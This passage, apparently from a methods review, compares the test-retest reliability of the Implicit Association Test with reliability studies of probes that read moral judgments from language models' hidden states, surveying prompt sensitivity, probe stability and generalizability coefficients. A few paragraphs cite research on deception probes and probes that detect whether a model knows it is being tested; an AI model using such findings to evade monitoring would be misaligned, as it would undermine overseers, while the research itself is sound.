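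Even in very large samples, the percentage of people in an extreme category is less reliable than the mean, because measurement error spreads scores out and puts too many people in the extremes. If D scores have a mean of 0.36 and an SD of 0.40, 23% of people score above 0.65 on one test, but only 15% have a long-run average that high. For preferences for Black people, the figures are 10% and 4%. A larger sample makes the 23% more precise but brings it no closer to 15%. Estimates of the share of the public with a "strong" implicit preference therefore need a correction for unreliability.

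A single score does the most harm when it is used to select people. Suppose an employer rejected the 10% of applicants with the highest scores. If everyone took the test again, only about a third of the rejected applicants would score in the top 10% again. Most of the others would have lost the job because of something that affected only their first score.

### The feedback that visitors receive

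Project Implicit also rejects this use, stating in its *Ethical Considerations* that the IAT "cannot and should not be used for diagnostic or selection purposes". Using it to choose jurors would be unjustifiable, for example, but using it to teach jurors about bias is appropriate. The page gives low reliability as the reason and also compares scores with blood pressure, which can depend on stress, tiredness or coffee. The *About the IAT* page on Project Implicit's newer site describes the tests as "reflective tools, not diagnostic tests".

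According to the list of frequently asked questions, visitors may get two different results because their attitude is weak or has changed, because they were tired or distracted, or because the test is not working well. The list leaves open whether changing scores are a fault, and recommends that visitors not treat any single score as something permanent about themselves. It also explains that a group of 100 people with pro-White scores will probably show more anti-Black behaviour over time than a group with pro-Black scores, but that predictions about any one member of either group are much less certain.

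These warnings are sound, but the same list explains the labels "slight", "moderate" and "strong" by how much faster the visitor was under one pairing, without giving a margin of error. Cummins and Hussey reproduce a personal result from January 2023 that used one of these labels. They report that Project Implicit has since stopped making these judgments in its feedback, and they welcome the change.

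Ratliff and Smith, who have both worked with Project Implicit, defend the cut-offs as somewhat conservative. Psychologists conventionally call a difference between two groups small, medium or large at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations (SD). With an SD of 0.5, the IAT's cut-offs correspond to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3. Ratliff and Smith explain that these are higher because a single score is less certain than a group mean. Replication Index objects that conventions for group differences are the wrong basis for judging individuals. The size of the adjustment supports this objection, because at the "moderate" cut-off it is only 0.2 SD, or 0.10 in D units, while the margin around one score, with the same SD, is ±0.69.

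In Gawronski and colleagues' studies, 46% of the variance in scores on indirect measures did not carry over to the next occasion, compared with 25% for self-report. Ratliff and Smith (2024) understate this difference in *The Implicit Association Test* when they write that most researchers accept the test as a valid and reliable measure of individual differences, "though perhaps with a bit more noise than self-report measures". They also say that the same person's score is likely to differ over time.

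Replication Index proposes printing a margin of error next to each score, as opinion polls do. It suggests that Project Implicit may avoid this because the margins would cover several labels and often both directions of preference. The margins would be that wide, at least if the score is read as a measure of a lasting attitude. With a mean of 0.36, an SD of 0.40 and a retest correlation of .50, a visitor who scores 0.35 today has a 95% chance of scoring between about −0.3 and 1.0 next time.

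## Setting up a reliability study for a probe of moral judgments

A researcher checks whether an IAT score repeats by testing the same person again after a week or two. Waiting has no effect on a language model, because its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same until someone trains it further, and nothing carries over from one prompt to the next. If the researcher gives the model the same moral case next week, the hidden state and the probe's readout will be almost identical.

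### Why rerunning a prompt is not a retest

The small remaining difference comes from rounding. A graphics processor rounds after every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this order depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles at once. The company's researchers asked an open model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every text. Then 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of the additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

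Such differences can grow when a model writes at length, because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across them, and a more precise number format removed the variation.

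Rounding affects a probe much less when it reads the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes to recognise sentiment or spam in three open models, and compared their classifications of the same texts across batch sizes and number formats. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of classifications changed. None of 201,960 changed when only the batch size varied and the most precise format was used. Once the models had started writing, the instability came from differences in the text they produced. Classifications changed in 12.9% of cases where two runs had produced different tokens, but in at most 0.15% where the tokens matched.

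A model's hidden states change so little when recomputed that an outsider can use them to check which model a company is running. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) recomputed hidden states and compared the largest numbers in each. Among the top 64, 99.2% had the same binary order of magnitude as in the original run. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, and rounding never caused a false alarm.

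A correlation near 1 between two runs of the same prompt shows only that the hardware works, much like computing a D score twice from the same key presses. Sampling several answers from the model produces some variation, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this measures the randomness of the sampling while the prompt's phrasing stays fixed. Researchers should still record the batch size and number format, because both can change the arithmetic. Even with that record, an exact rerun may not be possible. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that scheduling and software versions can also change the arithmetic.

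### What to vary

The second measurement has to differ from the first in some way the researcher chooses. Some changes should not affect a moral judgment, so any effect they have on the readout is error. Other changes justify a different judgment.

| What changes | Example | Should the judgment stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the case | "a dying child" or "a child who is about to die" | yes |
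| Frame or cue word | "is morally…" or "From a moral point of view, this is…" | yes, if both ask the same thing |
| Unrelated text before the case | an earlier question about cooking | yes |
| Related text before the case | the pharmacy had offered the medicine for free | no |
| Training texts and seed of the probe | another 1,000 labelled acts | yes |
| Layer and word position | layer 20 instead of layer 18 | only within a range chosen beforehand |
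| Model version | the same model after further training | not necessarily |

**Wording and frame.** It is hard to reword a case without changing its meaning a little. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 rephrase the items of three questionnaires, including one on morality, and two researchers corrected the new wording by hand. The team also gave both versions to 150 Americans. This check is useful because if people's answers also change, the new wording may have changed the question.

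A reliability study needs to vary how the prompt is framed, even between frames that look equivalent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that models stated. A probe's output depends on the same prompt, so relabelling may change its readings too.

The context that precedes a question can change a probe's readouts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on yes/no questions about ethics, then put a short conversation before the questions in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave reversed answers. The probe then scored unethical answers as more ethical than ethical ones. It is more likely that the probe had learned to detect which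 answer was expected than that the model had changed its judgment.

Their longer conversations, which tested a probe for factual truth, suggest a way to tell these apart. Readouts reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions. A study of moral judgments could include some cases that are related to the context and some that aren't. If the readouts for unrelated cases change too, the context has probably disturbed the measurement.

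Researchers often train a probe several times with different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. For a linear probe, this can tell them little about reliability. The usual fitting method has a single best solution for a given set of training texts, so a new seed changes little unless it also selects new texts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a better test of reliability, repeating its moral probes with three seeds that changed both the training texts and the probe's starting values.

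The researcher should then compare readouts case by case, because probes with equal accuracy can still disagree often. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, reports that probes for one model had an accuracy of .625 with each of three seeds. If a probe chooses between two answers, two probes with that accuracy could be wrong about entirely different cases and agree on only a quarter of all cases. The choice of test data also matters. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used probes to detect correct answers, scores hardly varied between seeds on familiar kinds of question, but on a different dataset their standard deviation reached about .20 for some models.

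The early layers of a model may not contain a moral judgment yet, so a low readout there does not show that the probe is unreliable. A researcher can choose the layer using separate cases and then check a few neighbouring layers. Taking the best layer each time adds noise. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes that detect whether a model is being tested, and found that the best layer typically moved across about a quarter of the model when the test items changed. Noël also processed the same data in 12 ways that all fitted one published description. They differed in details such as which tokens to leave out of an average, and this choice alone accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores.

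**Model version.** A new version of a model may judge differently because its developer trained it to. Its hidden states may also have changed, so that a probe trained on an earlier version no longer fits them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) kept its probes fixed and checked how far their readouts drifted across later versions of a model. For moral judgments, a researcher could run this check on cases whose answer nobody disputes. Developers can also change a version without announcing it, which is why Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises recording the date of every query.

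Not every study needs to vary all of these. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a paper on automated essay marking, left out one source of variation because it would never arise in actual marking. Similarly, a company that will only ever use one finished probe can leave differences between probes out of the error it calculates for its own decisions. A researcher making a claim about the model has to include those differences, since another team would train a different probe.

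### Ranking cases or ranking models

The IAT's reliability figures are correlations across people. One language model corresponds to one person, which isn't enough to compute a correlation, so a researcher has to decide what to rank.

A researcher can rank moral cases within a single model. The cases take the place of the people in an IAT study, and the researcher checks whether the acts with the highest readouts on one occasion also have the highest readouts on another. The researcher can instead rank many models, for instance by how severely they judge the same cases. These two rankings can differ greatly in reliability. For example, a probe might put the cases in the same order every time, even though the order of the models changes with each prompt.

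One objection to ranking models is that they are not a sample of individuals. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that psychologists calibrate a test on a defined population of people, and argues that the test's scores need not mean the same thing for anything else. It is unclear what the population would be for models, since many share training data and some are modified copies of others. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual and leave out Cronbach's alpha, because they see no clear way to build a proper sample. They also doubt an earlier attempt to create a sample by giving a model many personas, since the results could depend on which personas the researchers picked.

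*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) takes the opposite view and treats language models as a population of their own, with reproducible differences between model families. Even if that is right, having few models to compare remains a problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ranked five models on safety tests and estimated a reliability of .25, with a 95% confidence interval from .00 to .88. Probes add another difficulty because hidden states differ in format between models. Each model needs its own probe, so a higher readout may come from that probe's scale rather than from a harsher judgment.

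Ranking cases within one model avoids the objection because it requires a population of cases rather than models. The researcher can define that population, for example as everyday dilemmas from a particular collection. The choice of cases has a large effect on reliability. A set that ranges from littering to murder will produce high reliability for almost any probe, just as a mixed group of people does for the IAT.

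A repeatable ranking may also reflect little that is specific to the model being tested. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from a ranking of words that all the models shared, and 16.9% was specific to how one model rated particular words. About a third of the repeatable differences between words were therefore specific to one model. To study that third, a researcher can subtract the average of several models from each readout and test the reliability of what is left.

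Even the 16.9% may be too high, because each repetition used the same prompt. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), models stated their preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five prompt formats. Most of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's (87.6%) depended on the format.

### The generalizability coefficient

Classical test theory puts everything that fails to repeat into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides it by source. Suppose that a researcher ranks 100 cases within one model, writes several wordings of each, and has several probes read every wording. Apart from an overall average, each readout is then a sum:

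readout = case + wording + probe + case-by-wording + case-by-probe + wording-by-probe + residual.

The researcher wants to measure the case part. The wording, probe and wording-by-probe parts move all cases up or down together, so they don't affect the ranking. The case-by-wording part can change the ranking, because one wording may make theft look worse and lying look better. The case-by-probe part can change it too, because differently trained probes may shift the same cases in different directions. The residual is specific to each combination of case, wording and probe, and hardly any of it is random noise, since a rerun returns nearly the same number.

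The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the ranking that comes from the cases, after averaging over w wordings and p probes:

coefficient = C / (C + CW/w + CP/p + R/(w × p)).

C, CW, CP and R are the variances of the case part, the case-by-wording part, the case-by-probe part and the residual. If they make up .50, .30, .10 and .10 of the total, a single readout per case has a coefficient of .50 / 1.00 = .50. Averaging over five wordings and four probes reduces the error variance to .30/5 + .10/4 + .10/20 = .09 and raises the coefficient to .50 / .59 = .85.

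| Wordings | Probes | Readouts per case | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .50 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | .62 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | .81 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | .85 |

The last three rows use the same number of readouts. Using twenty probes with a single wording improves reliability little because they all read the same sentence, and averaging doesn't remove effects specific to that sentence. With one wording, even an unlimited number of probes would not raise the coefficient above .63. The Spearman-Brown formula would give .95 for twenty repetitions because it assumes that their errors are independent.

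A researcher can estimate the four variances by comparing pairs of readouts across the cases. Two readouts that share a wording, for example, have both C and CW in common. In this example the correlations would be:

| What differs between the two readouts | Correlation across cases |
|---|---|
| nothing (a rerun) | about 1.00 |
| the probe | .80 |
| the wording | .60 |
| the wording and the probe | .50 |

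A researcher who only retrained the probe would report a reliability of .80, but retraining it and changing the wording gives .50. The IAT's average reliabilities happen to be the same, .80 within a sitting and .50 across sittings, and they differ for a similar reason.

When a study has more sources of variation, researchers use an analysis of variance to estimate all the variances together. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) did this for 31 effects. When the true variance is small, the estimate can come out negative by chance, and researchers then report it as zero. The analysis must also match the study's design. Noël built 36 prompts by combining six descriptions of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use. An analysis that treated the prompts as independent gave a coefficient of .63, but the correct analysis, which accounted for the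 shared descriptions, gave .26.

The formula also shows that, in Noël's and Hung's studies, adding prompts or prompt formats would raise reliability far more than adding test items or repetitions. When Noël ranked four models by their scores with a single prompt, the coefficient was .018. Unlimited test items would have raised it only to .021, while unlimited prompts would have raised it to .54. In Hung's study, doubling the repetitions of each format from five to ten would raise the coefficient from .35 to .38, but doubling the formats would raise it to .52. Reaching .80 would take about 38 formats. None of these figures concerns moral judgments, and Noël's depend on very few models.

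### A stricter version for fixed cut-offs

A researcher can use the coefficient to judge whether the order of the cases will repeat. Often the readout itself matters, for instance if every case above 0.50 counts as "judged wrong". A wording that adds 0.10 to every readout keeps the order the same but moves some cases above 0.50. A stricter version, the dependability coefficient (Φ), therefore adds the wording, probe and wording-by-probe parts to the error. It corresponds to absolute agreement in a retest study.

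Suppose the wordings in the example add a variance of .15 and the probes add .05, on the same scale as before, and the combination of the two adds none. For a single readout, Φ is .50 / 1.20 = .42. With five wordings and four probes, it is .50 / (.59 + .03 + .0125) = .79.

By the same numbers, if readouts from one occasion have a standard deviation of 0.25 across cases, a single readout has a 95% margin of error of ±0.41. Stealing medicine, with a readout of 0.70, could therefore have a long-run average as low as 0.29, well on the acceptable side of 0.50. Averaging over five wordings and four probes cuts the margin to ±0.18, which puts the whole range above 0.50.

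The probe-output gap also needs the stricter version, because anything that raises every readout raises every gap unless the stated answers shift with it. New wordings can change the stated answers too, so the researcher should recompute the gap on each occasion and use it as the score.

### Where the comparison with the IAT fails

Repeating a measurement is much easier with a model than with a person. Nine IATs take a person 45 to 90 minutes, and few people come back for all of them. Noël's main analysis covered ten models and 36 prompts and took about six hours on a single graphics card. Most of the effort goes into writing new wordings and checking that they mean the same. A researcher who reports one wording and one probe therefore has much less excuse than a psychologist who gives one IAT.

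Models also don't get tired or improve with practice. As long as each case starts a new conversation, the order of the cases makes no difference, and the model can't remember its previous answer. So when a readout changes on a retest, the researcher knows exactly what was different, whereas psychologists can argue over why a person's IAT score changed. It may still be unclear whether the difference affected the model's judgment or only the probe's ability to read it.

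Unlike the IAT, probes need labels, which makes the comparison less favourable to them. If all the probes in a study learn from the same labels, they share any peculiarities of those labels, and the reliability coefficient includes these in the true score.

To measure the effect, a researcher can train probes on labels from different groups of people. Suppose that, of the .50 that belonged to the cases in the example, .35 appears with every set of labels and .15 only with the set in use. With five wordings and four probes, the coefficient is still .85 for claims limited to that set of labels, but it falls to .59 (.35 / .59) for claims meant to hold whoever did the labelling. If the groups have different ideas of what is wrong, as they may, the .15 reflects a real difference in what the probes measure. But a researcher who reports what "the model" judges to be wrong, without saying whose labels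 were used, has to count the .15 as error.

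## What has been measured so far in language models

Nobody appears to have run this full design on a probe of moral judgments, but researchers have measured parts of it. Some asked models the same moral questions in different forms and compared the written answers. Others retrained probes or changed the prompts that the probes read. They rarely measured probe readouts and stated answers on the same cases, so there is little direct evidence on which is more reliable.

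### Questionnaires in a changed form

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism (22 items), morality (30 items) and racism (8 items). They then repeated every item with one change: new wording, the answer options in reverse order, or "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the models.

| What changed | Sexism | Morality | Racism |
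|---|---|---|---|
| wording of the item | .57 | .63 | .62 |
| order of the options | .65 | .58 | .62 |
| final punctuation mark | .92 | .88 | .89 |

Jung and colleagues report acceptable reliability for new wording but a large drop for reversed options, although the two averages are about the same. They judged the two changes by different standards. They expected a consistency close to 1 for reversed options, because reversing them doesn't change the question and hardly affects people's answers. For new wording, the standard was the consistency of their American participants, after excluding six of the 150. Most models fell within the human range, but this test was lenient because a model failed only if its consistency would have made it an outlier among people.

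Some of the smaller models kept few of their answers when the options were reversed. On the sexism questionnaire, Llama 3.1 8B kept 27% and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%, while answering at random among the six options would give about 17%. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers about racism when the options were reversed but all of them when the punctuation changed, so a test of punctuation alone would have made it look perfectly reliable. A model that always picks the first option on the list would produce the same pattern.

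These shares are not reliability coefficients. They count a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" the same as a complete reversal, and they describe single answers, which are less steady than a score averaged over many items. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so some of the changes that appeared with new punctuation are probably sampling noise.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict what models do. For morality, they asked the models for advice on 37 to 60 dilemmas for each of five values, such as care and respect for authority, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice followed the value. How strongly models endorsed a value in the questionnaire correlated weakly or negatively with how much their advice favoured it. For sexism and racism, the researchers compared the scores with bias in reference letters and housing recommendations, and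 the correlations were negative. Models with low racism scores, for example, tended to show larger differences between the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users.

With only 16 models in this comparison, chance could produce a correlation anywhere between about −.5 and .5, so the individual figures are imprecise. Still, none of them suggests the strong positive correlation needed to predict a model's advice from its questionnaire score. The questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people (.47 between sexism and racism). They seem to measure something about the opinions models state, but it doesn't carry over to how the models respond in the tasks.

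### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

The largest study of moral verdicts is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, and they could also give no verdict. The researchers then changed the post or the instructions and counted how often the verdict changed.

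| What changed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| nothing (share of posts where three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| one sentence or trivial detail | 7.5% |
| a short persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| no instructions at all | 55.0% |

The system prompt is a separate message, usually from the developer, that comes before the user's text. Moving the instructions there added no information about the dilemma, yet it changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. The last row is less certain because, without instructions, the models gave free-form advice that another model had to turn into one of the five verdicts. Two people who checked a sample agreed on only 66% of the categories.

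Small edits seem to affect verdicts beyond the variation that comes from plain repetition, although much less than a new point of view does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits change verdicts about as often as repetition does, but their two figures are measured differently. The 8.3% for repetition counts every post where at least one of three runs disagreed, while the 7.5% for small edits compares a single new verdict with the majority of three. With two possible verdicts, a single rerun would disagree with the majority in about 3% to 6% of posts, which is a third to two-thirds of the rate at which three runs fail to agree. For GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, the range would be 1% to 3%, but small edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts.

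It is harder to say how much of the 24.3% is error. Two reviewers read 100 rewritten posts and found that each kept the original's core conflict. But the versions with a new point of view also dropped the forum's vocabulary, and people might judge a stranger's story differently from one told by the person asking. A comparison with human readers, like the one Jung and colleagues made for reworded items, would help.

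Verdicts changed most often in contested cases. Across all edits to the posts, models changed 54% of their "neither at fault" verdicts and 51% of their "both at fault" verdicts, but only 9% of their verdicts that the other party was at fault. A study that uses mostly clear cases will therefore find much higher consistency. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent in this study, changing 19% of their verdicts.

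Agreement between verdicts under the three sets of structured instructions was 67.6%. This gives a kappa of .55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the figures on moral verdicts here, this kappa is the closest to a reliability coefficient. It is also close to the IAT's average retest correlation of .50, though the two are not strictly comparable.

Developers can make verdicts more consistent without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards it gave its own moral arguments. Reversing the two options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But when the model was given each side's account of the same conflict, it sided with both narrators in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt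 reduced verdict changes under reversed options to 2.1% and siding with both narrators to 26.8%. Four random examples reduced verdict changes to 4.3%, which would have looked like a success if the researchers had only tested reversed options, but siding with both narrators rose slightly, to 48.8%.

### What researchers have read from hidden states

Researchers studying moral content inside models have mostly looked at where it is and how it is organised. They repeat their measurements in some ways, but not to estimate reliability.

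Liga and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that affect its moral answers are specific to morality. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect. In some pairs the difference was moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and in others it involved another norm, such as prudence or good manners. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended category, and the researchers kept the 227 on which they largely agreed. They then gave the phrases to 14 open models, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is".

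They looked first at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. In each model, they had located ten heads that shift the moral answer when their output is copied from one version of a phrase to the other. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs about rude or imprudent acts (a ratio of 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

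Liga and colleagues also examined features, recurring patterns that a separately trained network finds in the hidden states. The features that seemed to mark moral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about.

Both results matter for training probes. A probe for "wrong" could respond to anything bad, including bad manners. If every training text ends in "is morally", the probe could also depend on that phrase, and its readouts would then agree with each other as long as the phrase stayed. Liga and colleagues tested the heads and features without the word, but they did not estimate how repeatable the readouts for individual cases are.

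The models do represent which norm is at stake. When asked what a phrase "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the prompts. The located heads also affect the output. In 400 scenarios from another collection, removing them reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1% to 3%. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

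**Probes retrained on new samples.** *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to a retest of moral probes. Its probes distinguish moral from neutral sentences, with one probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The probes' weights were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of about .26, compared with .01 for six non-moral topics. The model therefore seems to represent different moral concerns separately, but with something in common.

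Each probe learned from only 32 pairs of sentences. To see whether its weights depended on the particular pairs, Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 new samples from the same 32, allowing repeats, and retrained the probe on each. In the first six of the model's 16 layers, the average similarity between the new and original weights was .74 to .80. In later layers, the average was above .80, the threshold for calling the weights stable. Accuracy was close to perfect at nearly all layers, so it did not show that the early weights were less stable.

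The similarities also overestimate what another team would find, because every new sample came from the same 32 pairs. If a probe's weights were a simple average over its training pairs, a similarity of c with the original would imply a similarity of about 2 − 1/c² between two probes trained on separate pairs. By this formula, .80 becomes .44 and .74 becomes .17. The conversion is rough, since these probes are not simple averages, and probes with different weights can still give similar readouts. But it suggests that this study's standard for "stable" is modest. The six concerns may also overlap more than .26 indicates, because random error lowers the similarity between probes just as it lowers correlations between tests.

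The random start of training also affected how similar the six probes were. In an earlier run without a fixed seed, their average similarity jumped between about .28 and .38 from one saved version of the model to another, and fixing the seed removed the jumps. Training stopped after 50 passes through the data, so these probes may not have reached the single best solution.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* trained probes to read which ethical theories a model draws on at each of four reasoning steps. Another language model supplied the labels, which were mixtures such as 40% duty and 30% consequences. The researchers used 350 scenarios for training, 75 for choosing settings and 75 for testing. All the steps from a scenario went into the same set, so a probe could not succeed on the test by recognising a scenario from training. The study therefore tests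 whether a probe works on new scenarios, but not whether its readout stays the same when a scenario is reworded.

The probes predicted the mixtures 17% to 22% better than a baseline that used only the position of the step. In Llama 3.3 70B, 26 of 81 layers were almost as good as the best one, so the choice of layer is less of a concern. But in Qwen 2.5 72B, probe training failed at 23 late layers, where the error was above 1 and reached almost 12, compared with 0.14 at the best layer. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and draw no conclusions from those layers, which is sensible because a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Retraining with other settings could show whether these layers contain it.

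In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict how strongly people associate an act with each of ten moral categories, such as harm, cheating or loyalty. They tested 23 models on 16,135 acts. Even in the best model, the probe explained only 26% of the variance in human ratings of new acts (R² = .26), or 34% for care and harm.

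The R² of .26 may be low partly because Li and colleagues used acts that a single person had rated, and errors in those ratings limit how well any probe can do. If two people's ratings of the same acts correlated only .50, a perfect probe would reach an R² of .50, and .26 would be about half the maximum. Li and colleagues tested how well a probe fits new acts, but not how closely two probes, or two wordings of the same act, would agree.

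Li and colleagues also trained four models to output the human verdicts. The models' accuracy on new acts rose to between .69 and .78, but the similarities between acts in their hidden states barely changed. Training can therefore change a model's verdicts while barely changing its internal organisation, which is one way a gap between probe and output could arise.

None of these probes reads a model's moral judgment of a particular case. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe for yes/no questions about ethics that comes closer, but its readouts reversed after a short conversation about an "opposite day".

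### Direct tests of whether probes are stable

Researchers applied ideas from psychological testing to the insides of language models before probes of moral content became common. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, studied word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. To check test-retest reliability, they retrained the embeddings with new random seeds. To check internal consistency, they compared the bias scores of different words. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied probes that learn without labels by searching for a feature that behaves like truth. The probes often instead found the most prominent feature, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

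Most of the recent tests are of probes for truth or correctness. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher readout than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of .50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that recomputing the hidden states on different hardware changed the AUC of probes on medical questions by at most about .02.

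Retraining on similar data usually has a small effect too. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, the accuracy of grammar probes had a standard deviation of .00 to .06 across three seeds. But for one model the three accuracies were .60, .48 and .63, so a single run could have suggested either a weak signal or none.

A probe can give steady results without having found anything. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested a probe for conflicts between a text and what the model had memorised. At a fixed layer, the probe's AUC had a standard deviation of at most .025 when the researchers regenerated the data and at most .10 across 20 training splits. But a random set of weights also gives the same AUC every time on the same data, and the probe did not clearly beat random weights at enough layers to meet the researchers' own standard.

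The average level of the readouts can be less stable than their accuracy. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used 30 versions of a model, each trained further to play a persona. The researchers trained a new truth probe on each version, and all 30 probes had an accuracy of about .96. They then scored 14,400 statements with the original probe and the new ones. The persona training lowered the average readout by 0.32, but switching to the new probes lowered it by 0.40. The original and new probes showed almost the same effect of the persona training, so comparisons made with one probe held up, but comparing one model's readouts from the original probe with another's from a new probe would have been misleading.

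Results for reworded inputs conflict. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction separated honest from dishonest models almost perfectly (an AUC of at least .9997), but its AUC fell to between .52 and .59 on reworded questions. Replacing a few words lowered the AUC as much as translating the question into another language and back. If wording were the only problem, heavier rewording should have lowered it more, so part of the drop may have another cause, such as the questions being new.

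*The Confidence Manifold* found the opposite. A probe for correct answers kept an AUC of .93 on new questions with rephrased answers. But this was a much easier test, because the rephrasing only added openings such as "To be precise" to the same answer.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used stronger changes: typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. They also retrained the probe on each changed version, so that a failure would mean the information had become harder to read, and not just that the probe had learned from different wording. In all four model families they tested, whether a statement was true became harder to read as the text grew less like ordinary writing.

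Haller and colleagues also make a rare comparison between a readout and a stated answer under the same changes. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true/false statements, both started with an AUC of at least .96. As the statements became stranger, the model's stated probability of "true" got worse faster than the linear probe did (standardised slopes of −.64 and −.43). The readout was therefore more robust on this one model and dataset, but the probe had the advantage of being retrained for every change, and the model was not.

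Probe results differ most when the text around a statement changes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer and the training dataset each explained less than 3%. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found that two truth probes with perfect held-out accuracy in one setting had AUCs of .08 and .99 when tested on the same trials in another setting.

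Noël separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the test items. Two directions built from the same prompt but different items had a similarity of .9995. The similarity fell to .37 when the directions were built from different prompts meant to capture the same idea. Checking a probe only on new items would therefore have shown almost perfect stability. Depending on the prompt, larger models seemed either more or less aware of being tested, with correlations between size and score ranging from −.99 to .94. This is the most complete reliability study of a readout so far, but it ranks models rather than cases and isn't about morality.

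A probe can also fail on inputs that fit none of its labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), several probes trained on true and false statements confidently assigned one of these labels to statements that were neither. A probe trained only on right and wrong acts may do the same with morally neutral acts.

### Why held-out accuracy doesn't fill the gap

Most of these studies report held-out accuracy, the share of new cases the probe labels correctly. None gives a generalizability coefficient for probe readouts of moral cases when both the wording and the probe are varied.

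A probe's accuracy puts only a loose limit on its reliability. Suppose half the cases are morally wrong and half acceptable, and a probe is 90% accurate with each of two wordings, calling half the cases wrong each time. Its verdicts could agree on anywhere from 80% of cases (a kappa of .60) to all of them, depending on how much its mistakes overlap. At 75% accuracy, kappa could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Near-perfect accuracy under both wordings would guarantee close agreement, but researchers seldom test both.

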